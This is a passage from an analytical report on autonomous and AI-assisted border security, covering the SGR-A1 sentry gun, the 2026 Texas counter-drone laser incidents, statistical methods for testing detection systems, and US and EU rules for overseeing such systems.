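Samsung said the SGR-A1 needed a human command to fire. In 2007 it told Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The army tested the robots in the DMZ that year. Engadget reported that people would control the guns and that the robots would alert a command centre. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites army officials who said the robot could detect, warn and provide suppressive fire. Their description leaves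 unclear who would give the order to fire.

Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said in 2007 that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green inferred from this that the robot was able to make that decision. This is weak evidence, because an engineer could say the same about a gun that cannot fire by itself. Stronger evidence comes from a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Navy's research office, which Velez-Green cites as confirming an autonomous function.

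Some of the accounts may be compatible. If the gun had an automatic mode that the army kept switched off, the university report would be right about the machine and Engadget would be right about how it was used. But Huh denied that the gun had the capability, so his statement fits only if the report was wrong or Samsung had changed the design. Samsung also had a reason to deny it. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said South Korea had received "a lot of bad press" about killer robots. Velez-Green concluded that nobody could be sure. A gun with its automatic mode switched off looks the same from outside as one that lacks the mode, but an independent inspection of the gun and its software could resolve the question.

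The software's definition of a target matters as much as who fired. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any person in the DMZ as an enemy. He defended this on the grounds that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are there. Yet the man who climbed the fence in November 2020 was defecting, and the man who crossed in January 2022 was leaving the South. The North Korean soldier who reached an outpost in 2012 knocked on the door. In each case a report of a person in the DMZ would have been correct, but firing would probably have been wrong. A gun that recognised raised hands would protect someone who knew it was there, but not someone walking away from it.

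Velez-Green argues for letting such a gun fire without waiting because attackers may come in waves or shoot from cover, and one operator cannot control several guns at once. The attack from Gaza at 114 points shows that this is a real problem. But he thought autonomous guns would do more harm than good on the US border with Mexico, where most people who cross are not a military threat. Force would be wrong there even if the sensor made no mistakes.

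### Two laser shots in Texas

The two American incidents involved a laser that disables drones with heat. In the first, it is certain that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, closed the airspace over El Paso. Late on 10 February 2026, it imposed a ten-day ban on flights there, which it lifted about eight hours later, according to *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

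The rest of the account comes largely from anonymous officials. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, cited two who said that the Pentagon had allowed CBP to use the laser, which led to the closure. A US official told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). Several sources gave the same account in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*, as did one of the two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

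The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, at first blamed a cartel drone and said "the threat has been neutralized". *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reported that officials then gave testing of the laser as the reason. Two months later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) described the object as Mylar balloons, without qualification. But *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) had reported in February that CBP hit nothing. CBP therefore probably fired at a balloon, but it is less clear that it brought one down.

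The shot was cheap, but the closure cancelled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people. The false alarm was only partly responsible for that harm. The FAA ordered the closure because CBP had fired without coordinating with it, so a shot at a real cartel drone could also have closed the airport.

The government confirmed more about the second incident. In a joint statement, the FAA, CBP and the Pentagon acknowledged that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. Members of Congress notified by officials said the drone belonged to CBP. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the military hit it on 25 February and that the news emerged the next day, when the FAA closed more airspace. CBP had not told the military task force that it was flying there. Commercial flights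 were unaffected this time. In March, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general for a joint investigation.

### A safety test for aircraft

In March the military and the FAA tested the laser in New Mexico. Testers fired it for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767, and officials said it did no damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check an automatic system that stops the operator from firing when it detects an aircraft. At one point the laser shut down unexpectedly because it picked up a signal from an unrelated airliner that was miles away, approaching Albuquerque.

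That lock makes the system err towards shutting down, which is the safer mistake because a needless shutdown usually means only a missed shot, while a needless shot can kill people. However, it does not protect balloons, which send no signal. In April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger planes, but it did not address whether operators could recognise their target. The finding should reassure airline passengers, but it would not have prevented CBP from mistaking a balloon for a drone.

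The military used the laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) called the drones hostile because they directly supported activities that physically threatened US personnel. Mexico said they were commercial-style drones that smugglers used to watch the authorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, but they show how broadly "hostile" can be applied. If watching agents is enough, a journalist's or rancher's drone could look much the same as a smuggler's from a distance.

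By early September the laser had destroyed 11 drones, and officials credited it with a 75 per cent fall in suspected drone activity in the valley. According to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, they acknowledged that the drone operators might have moved elsewhere. A fall in alerts near a surveillance tower is uncertain for the same reason. DroneXL's *Army's $3-a-Shot Laser Cuts Cartel Drone Flights 75%, Military Says* noted that the military had not disclosed the baseline. A shot costs about $3, so price gives the laser's operators little reason to hesitate.

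Lasers destroyed fewer than half of the roughly 300 drones stopped in 2026. The military also jams drones electronically, which sends some back towards their operators. Jamming does less harm to a lawful owner, who may get the drone back.

*Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praising a more automated weapon, which he said "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats in a June test. Hitting incoming targets on a test range is evidence that the system can detect and aim, but it doesn't show how often the system would fire at a balloon.

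### What a person can add in seconds

People decided to fire in both Texas incidents, so having a human in the loop is not enough to prevent mistakes. For the gun in the example to stay within its limit, an operator could approve at most about one in 5,500 false alarms. A second operator would help less than you would calculate by multiplying their error rates if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

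A person adds most by knowing something the sensor does not detect. At Fort Hancock the vital fact was that CBP had a drone in the air, which the operator could not have learned from the screen. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in 67 seconds, which leaves little time to telephone another agency, so flight plans have to be on the operator's screen before the alert arrives.

An operator supervising an autonomous gun has even less opportunity to intervene. Velez-Green accepted that the operator probably could not foresee a wrongful attack and might be able to switch the gun off only after it had shot the first victims. The operator would limit the number of deaths but could not be relied on to prevent them.

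Many alerts do not need a response within seconds. Austin Doctor, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told CBS News in February that cartels had not used armed drones inside the United States and mainly used drones for surveillance. Soldiers can usually track a drone that is only filming while they find out whose it is. If they lose it, they miss one chance to stop a smuggler's lookout, which is far less serious than an attack on an outpost.

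## Testing and overseeing autonomous security systems

The soldiers at Fort Hancock shot down CBP's drone because nobody had told them it was there. An earlier trial with another agency's drone in the air would probably have exposed this failure to communicate. Field trials would also have revealed many of the failures on other borders. The simplest field trial is a series of controlled crossings in which testers check how each stage of the detection chain handles each walker.

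### Following each crossing to the end

Suppose testers stage 100 crossings past a group of AI towers, with these invented results.

| Step | Crossings that reached it | Crossings that passed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Alert | 92 | 90 | 98% |
| Identification | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Dispatch | 72 | 60 | 83% |
| Interception | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Recorded result | 45 | 36 | 80% |

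The vendor could truthfully advertise that its towers raised an alert for 90 per cent of crossings, even though agents caught only 45 per cent of the walkers. The breakdown also helps the agency decide what to improve. Perfect sensors would add about four interceptions, while raising identification from 80 to 95 per cent would add about eight. Results for the later steps are less certain because fewer crossings reach them. With 45 interceptions out of 60, the true rate could be from about 63 to 84 per cent.

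Operators must behave during a trial as they do on an ordinary night, so dispatchers and patrols should not know about it. A few supervisors need to know so they can call off a dangerous response. Staged crossings should also be rare. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the Sandia experiments suggested, and operators who expect three test walkers every shift will watch more closely than usual.

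Testers should choose the routes and methods themselves and not tell the vendor, because the makers of the radiation portals had practised on the test materials. Past failures suggest methods to try. People posing as intruders could crawl, ride a bicycle, go through a drain, shine a laser pen at a camera or cross in a storm. Several groups could cross at once while someone cuts the cameras' communications. The trial should also include harmless activity, such as hikers and cattle passing by. For an armed system, it should include a person with raised hands, a party balloon and another agency's drone. Testers should disconnect the weapon and have the system record when it would have fired.

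### How many crossings are enough

If a system detects a share p of crossings, its chance of detecting all of n independent crossings is pⁿ. When p is 0.9, that chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 crossings and 4.7 per cent for 29. If a system detects all 29, we can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it detects more than 90 per cent of crossings, because a system with a rate of 90 per cent or lower would detect all 29 less than one time in 20. Showing a rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 crossings without a miss.

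A good system can easily fail the shortest test. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but requires more crossings.

| Misses allowed | Crossings needed to show more than 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

Testers need about 180 crossings, with up to 11 misses allowed, to give a system that detects 95 per cent of crossings a four-in-five chance of passing. They must set the number of crossings, allowed misses and attempts in advance. A vendor allowed ten attempts at the 29-crossing test would have a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once with a system that detects exactly 90 per cent.

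These calculations also assume that the test crossings are independent and resemble real ones. If 29 people walk up the same trail on one clear night, the test shows little about other trails or conditions. Testing every combination of day or night, good or bad weather, and walking or crawling would take 232 crossings, 29 for each of the eight combinations. An agency that cannot run that many should test the hardest combinations and publish a list of those it left out.

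### What a weapon would have to prove

Testers can measure false alarms without staging intrusions, by running the system and checking every alert. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). This falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3, so after T days without a false alarm, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/T a day. After thirty days that limit is still about 36 false alarms a year, and it takes three years without one to bring it down to about one a year. Storms make false alarms cluster, so a month without any in the dry season is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

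A false alarm every few days is acceptable in a system that only notifies agents, but not in one that fires by itself. In the earlier gun example, shooting an innocent person was 1,000 times as bad as letting an attacker through, and the sensors registered 990 harmless movements a day. The same reasoning shows how long the gun would have to run without being able to fire before anyone could trust it.

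| | 10 attackers a day | 1 attacker a day |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable false alarm rate | 1 in 110,000 movements | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Harmless movements needed without a mistake | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Time needed at one site | 11 months | 9 years |
| Time needed if the gun makes one mistake | 17 months | 14 years |

Requiring an operator to approve each shot does not shorten the test, because the gun and operator together must meet the same limit. Running the trial at 12 sites at once would cut the 11 months to four weeks, but the sites would have to differ enough to expose different mistakes. Someone who considered a wrongful shooting only 100 times as bad as a missed attacker would need a trial a tenth as long. At most borders, armed attackers appear far less often than once a day, so no practical trial could justify automatic fire at people.

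### Fixed thresholds, full logs and repeat tests

CBP lowered SBInet's minimum values while Boeing was still testing the system, so an agency should publish its thresholds before a trial starts. The thresholds should include a limit on false alarms, which SBInet's key performance parameters lacked, and a limit on unresolved alerts. Unresolved alerts may be real or false, so the possible range for a system's precision is as wide as the share left unresolved. For the southwestern sensors in 2005, that range was 62 percentage points.

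The log should record each alert's time, place, software version, image, operator's response and outcome. It should also record when each sensor was out of service.

An update can change any of these results. GDIT's Mike Wagner told Defense One, in an article carried by Washington Technology, that designing for remote updates lets the company "quickly validate on our side" that new technology works before sending it to the towers. Vendors should do this, but their engineers choose both the change and the test. CBP could keep its own library of recorded crossings and harmless movements, which the vendor has never seen, and run each new version on it overnight. Comparing the results with the old version's would quickly show whether a fix for cyclists had also made the system miss smugglers on bicycles. But recordings cannot show whether the radar would have noticed a person or the camera would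 have turned the right way, so major updates also need new staged crossings.

### What the published guidance covers

The US Department of Defense has the most detailed official rules for this kind of testing. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of weapons and other systems that use AI. Testers must hold an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the developers' data. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and misleading inputs. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. Together, these rules would have prevented much of the trouble with the radiation portals.

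The manual also calls for testing operators along with the machine, including their workload and their ability to notice and correct unexpected behaviour. A trial that followed it would have shown how South Korean soldiers respond to 320 false alarms a day.

It has three gaps for border systems. It applies to the Pentagon, not to CBP. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test methods for them are not mature. A drone that had learned to fly or search through reinforcement learning would be at least partly outside the document's scope. It also requires "scientific rigor" without specifying a number of trials or a confidence level, so a programme could claim to comply after a handful of test crossings.

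Some of this vagueness reflects the difficulty of testing AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that the methods and tools are "still emerging" and that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively. No set of trials can cover every combination of terrain, weather and behaviour. But the calculations for 29 or 299 crossings do not depend on how the software works, so testers can apply them to a neural network as easily as to a ground sensor.

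In a review of the Pentagon's weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers in a programme's planning, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models of the equipment and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Involving testers earlier would also help DHS, whose test office has had to concentrate on programmes already in testing.

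### The White House rules for high-impact AI

The main rules for civilian agencies come from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB considers an AI use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that several uses close to border security are high-impact, including tracking people for law enforcement, detecting weapons, and moving vehicles or using force in ways that could seriously injure someone. Having a person make the final decision does not automatically exempt a system.

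Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. If a system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. On paper, this requirement is the strongest power to stop a system like a border tower.

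OMB's testing rule sets no minimum detection rate, limit on false alarms or required number of trials. An agency without access to the vendor's software may give the vendor test data and accept the vendor's results. The agency cannot safely reuse those data, because the vendor could tune its software to them. OMB encourages agencies to check for such tuning in the systems they buy but does not require it.

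Agencies can avoid the requirements in several ways. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would make the system less safe or seriously impede critical operations, but must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact does not meet that definition.

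DHS has relied heavily on the last option. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported a decision. It would be a mistake to apply that argument to surveillance towers, even though an agent looks at each alert before acting. An agent who drives to a place only because a tower sent an alert is relying on the tower, and no agent reviews the cases in which the tower fails to report someone. OMB counts cases in which AI "silently declines to take an action" among the risks to manage.

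Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with AI risk management requirements. DHS was among those that had published no update by then, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. A partial government shutdown had affected the department for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay, but DHS had known the deadline for a year.

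DHS updated its AI inventory in July and filled in most of the missing safeguards (FedScoop, *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, 2026). But CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact without explanation and deleted its earlier entries on managing the tool's risks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. Waivers were rare across the government, perhaps because reclassifying a system has much the same effect with less paperwork. OMB requires agencies to publish their reasons for these decisions as well as for waivers, so enforcing that rule would be an easy first step.

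### Oversight inside DHS

DHS's purchasing rules provide a way to require a better test of the towers, because the director of the department's test office must approve the test plan. CBP had not begun testing future tower deployments when GAO reviewed the programme, so the director could still require blind crossings and a limit on false alarms.

The rest of the oversight system is weaker than it was. In October 2025, DHS decided to dissolve the Office of Program Accountability and Risk Management, which had run the reviews at which senior officials decided whether a programme could proceed. DHS said this would reduce redundancy and make oversight more efficient. In January 2026, officials did not know who would decide whether a programme had broken its cost or schedule limits. By May, the procurement office was setting up a division to take over some of the work. DHS had also suspended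 its department-wide requirements review council in 2024, at Congress's instruction, and in November 2025 it withdrew the manual that defined key performance parameters.

GAO reports that a federal cybersecurity programme postponed its operational test, and that officials blamed the delay partly on the office's closure and partly on a lapse in funding.

DHS also has less capacity to review how the towers affect the people they monitor. GAO found that DHS law enforcement agencies did not have to consult the department's civil rights office about possible bias in detection and monitoring technology. DHS later dismissed almost all of that office's staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Axing of Oversight Complied With Funding Law, GAO Says* (2025).

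Outside auditors can publish their findings but cannot order a test, and CBP declined GAO's advice to test the fixed towers fully. Congress can withhold money, as it did with the radiation portals. Section 90004 also makes tower funding depend on testing, but lets CBP set the standard. A regulator can do much more when an agency needs its permission, as the FAA has shown. Two months after the FAA closed El Paso's airspace, the military had tested the laser near aircraft and signed a safety agreement.

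### The Pentagon's test office and Directive 3000.09

Different rules apply when the military supplies the weapon. Its test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, wrote the manual on AI and oversees tests of major weapons. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, then titled Secretary of Defense, ordered it to cut staff and functions that the law did not require. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). After the order, the office removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

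Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and help deliver weapons faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the cuts streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff said they had more programmes than they could handle or lacked expertise in some of them. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff whose office has been cut have an interest in saying this, but their account fits the numbers. A single failure the size of SBInet would also cost more than three years of those savings.

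The office has even less oversight of fast-track purchases, which skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Fast-track programmes are the most likely to supply new counter-drone weapons quickly.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, including after software changes. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons that a person supervises are exempt, so a sentry gun protecting an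 outpost might not be reviewed.

The directive binds the Pentagon but not CBP, and it would have done little to prevent the two laser shots in Texas, because people decided to fire. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Neither a clearer definition nor human authority would help an operator who cannot tell a balloon from a drone, so any such rule needs a test of what the operator can recognise.

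### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk any AI meant to detect, recognise or identify people in border control, apart from checks of travel documents. Suppliers must manage risks, keep logs, meet suitable standards of accuracy and allow human oversight. Suppliers of border systems assess their own compliance, without involving an outside body. The law excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army's sentry gun.

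The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for border systems.

### The case against heavy testing

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also harms people. An army under attack may reasonably prefer an imperfect weapon today to a proven one next year. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In November, Hegseth issued guidance to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

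An agency can use a system's alerts while it tests whether the system should act on them. A sentry gun can watch, warn and alert soldiers from its first day, and record when it would have fired. Each harmless movement then adds to the evidence of how often it would fire by mistake. In an attack, commanders could still let the gun fire under supervision, knowing how many mistakes it had made so far. Testing a system that only sends alerts takes little staff time. If each staged crossing takes two people two hours, 29 crossings use 116 working hours, about what agents in the opening example lose to false alerts in three days.

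Fast software updates make the objection stronger. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon adopted these procedures in September 2026, and a vendor that updates its towers every month cannot wait a year for each approval. Testing new versions on stored recordings solves much of this problem, because it takes hours and needs no walkers. It would not be enough for a weapon that fires by itself. If testers have to repeat the 11-month trial after every update that could affect a decision to fire, the vendor must either update less often or leave the decision to a person.

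Field use can reveal problems that are hard to foresee, such as Anduril's cyclists, and supporters can also argue, as SBInet's officials did, that an agency learns most from it. But an agency learns what a system adds only if it plans to measure it. CBP has an unusually good chance to do so because it will install about 15 towers a month until 2034. Each month it could list 30 suitable sites, far enough apart that a tower at one would not divert people to another, and randomly choose 15 to get towers first. Comparing arrests, footprints and deaths at the two sets of sites would show what the towers changed, without delaying the programme.

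Strict thresholds can also block a useful improvement. A tower that detects 80 per cent of walkers would fail a 90 per cent test, even if the ground sensors it replaces detect only 50 per cent. The agency should test the old equipment on the same staged crossings and judge the new tower partly by the difference. If the new tower also raises no more false alarms, the agency should probably buy it and report the missed target. The same reasoning would support an automatic gun only if it made fewer wrongful shots than the soldiers it replaced, and passing the 29-crossing test would not show whether it did.
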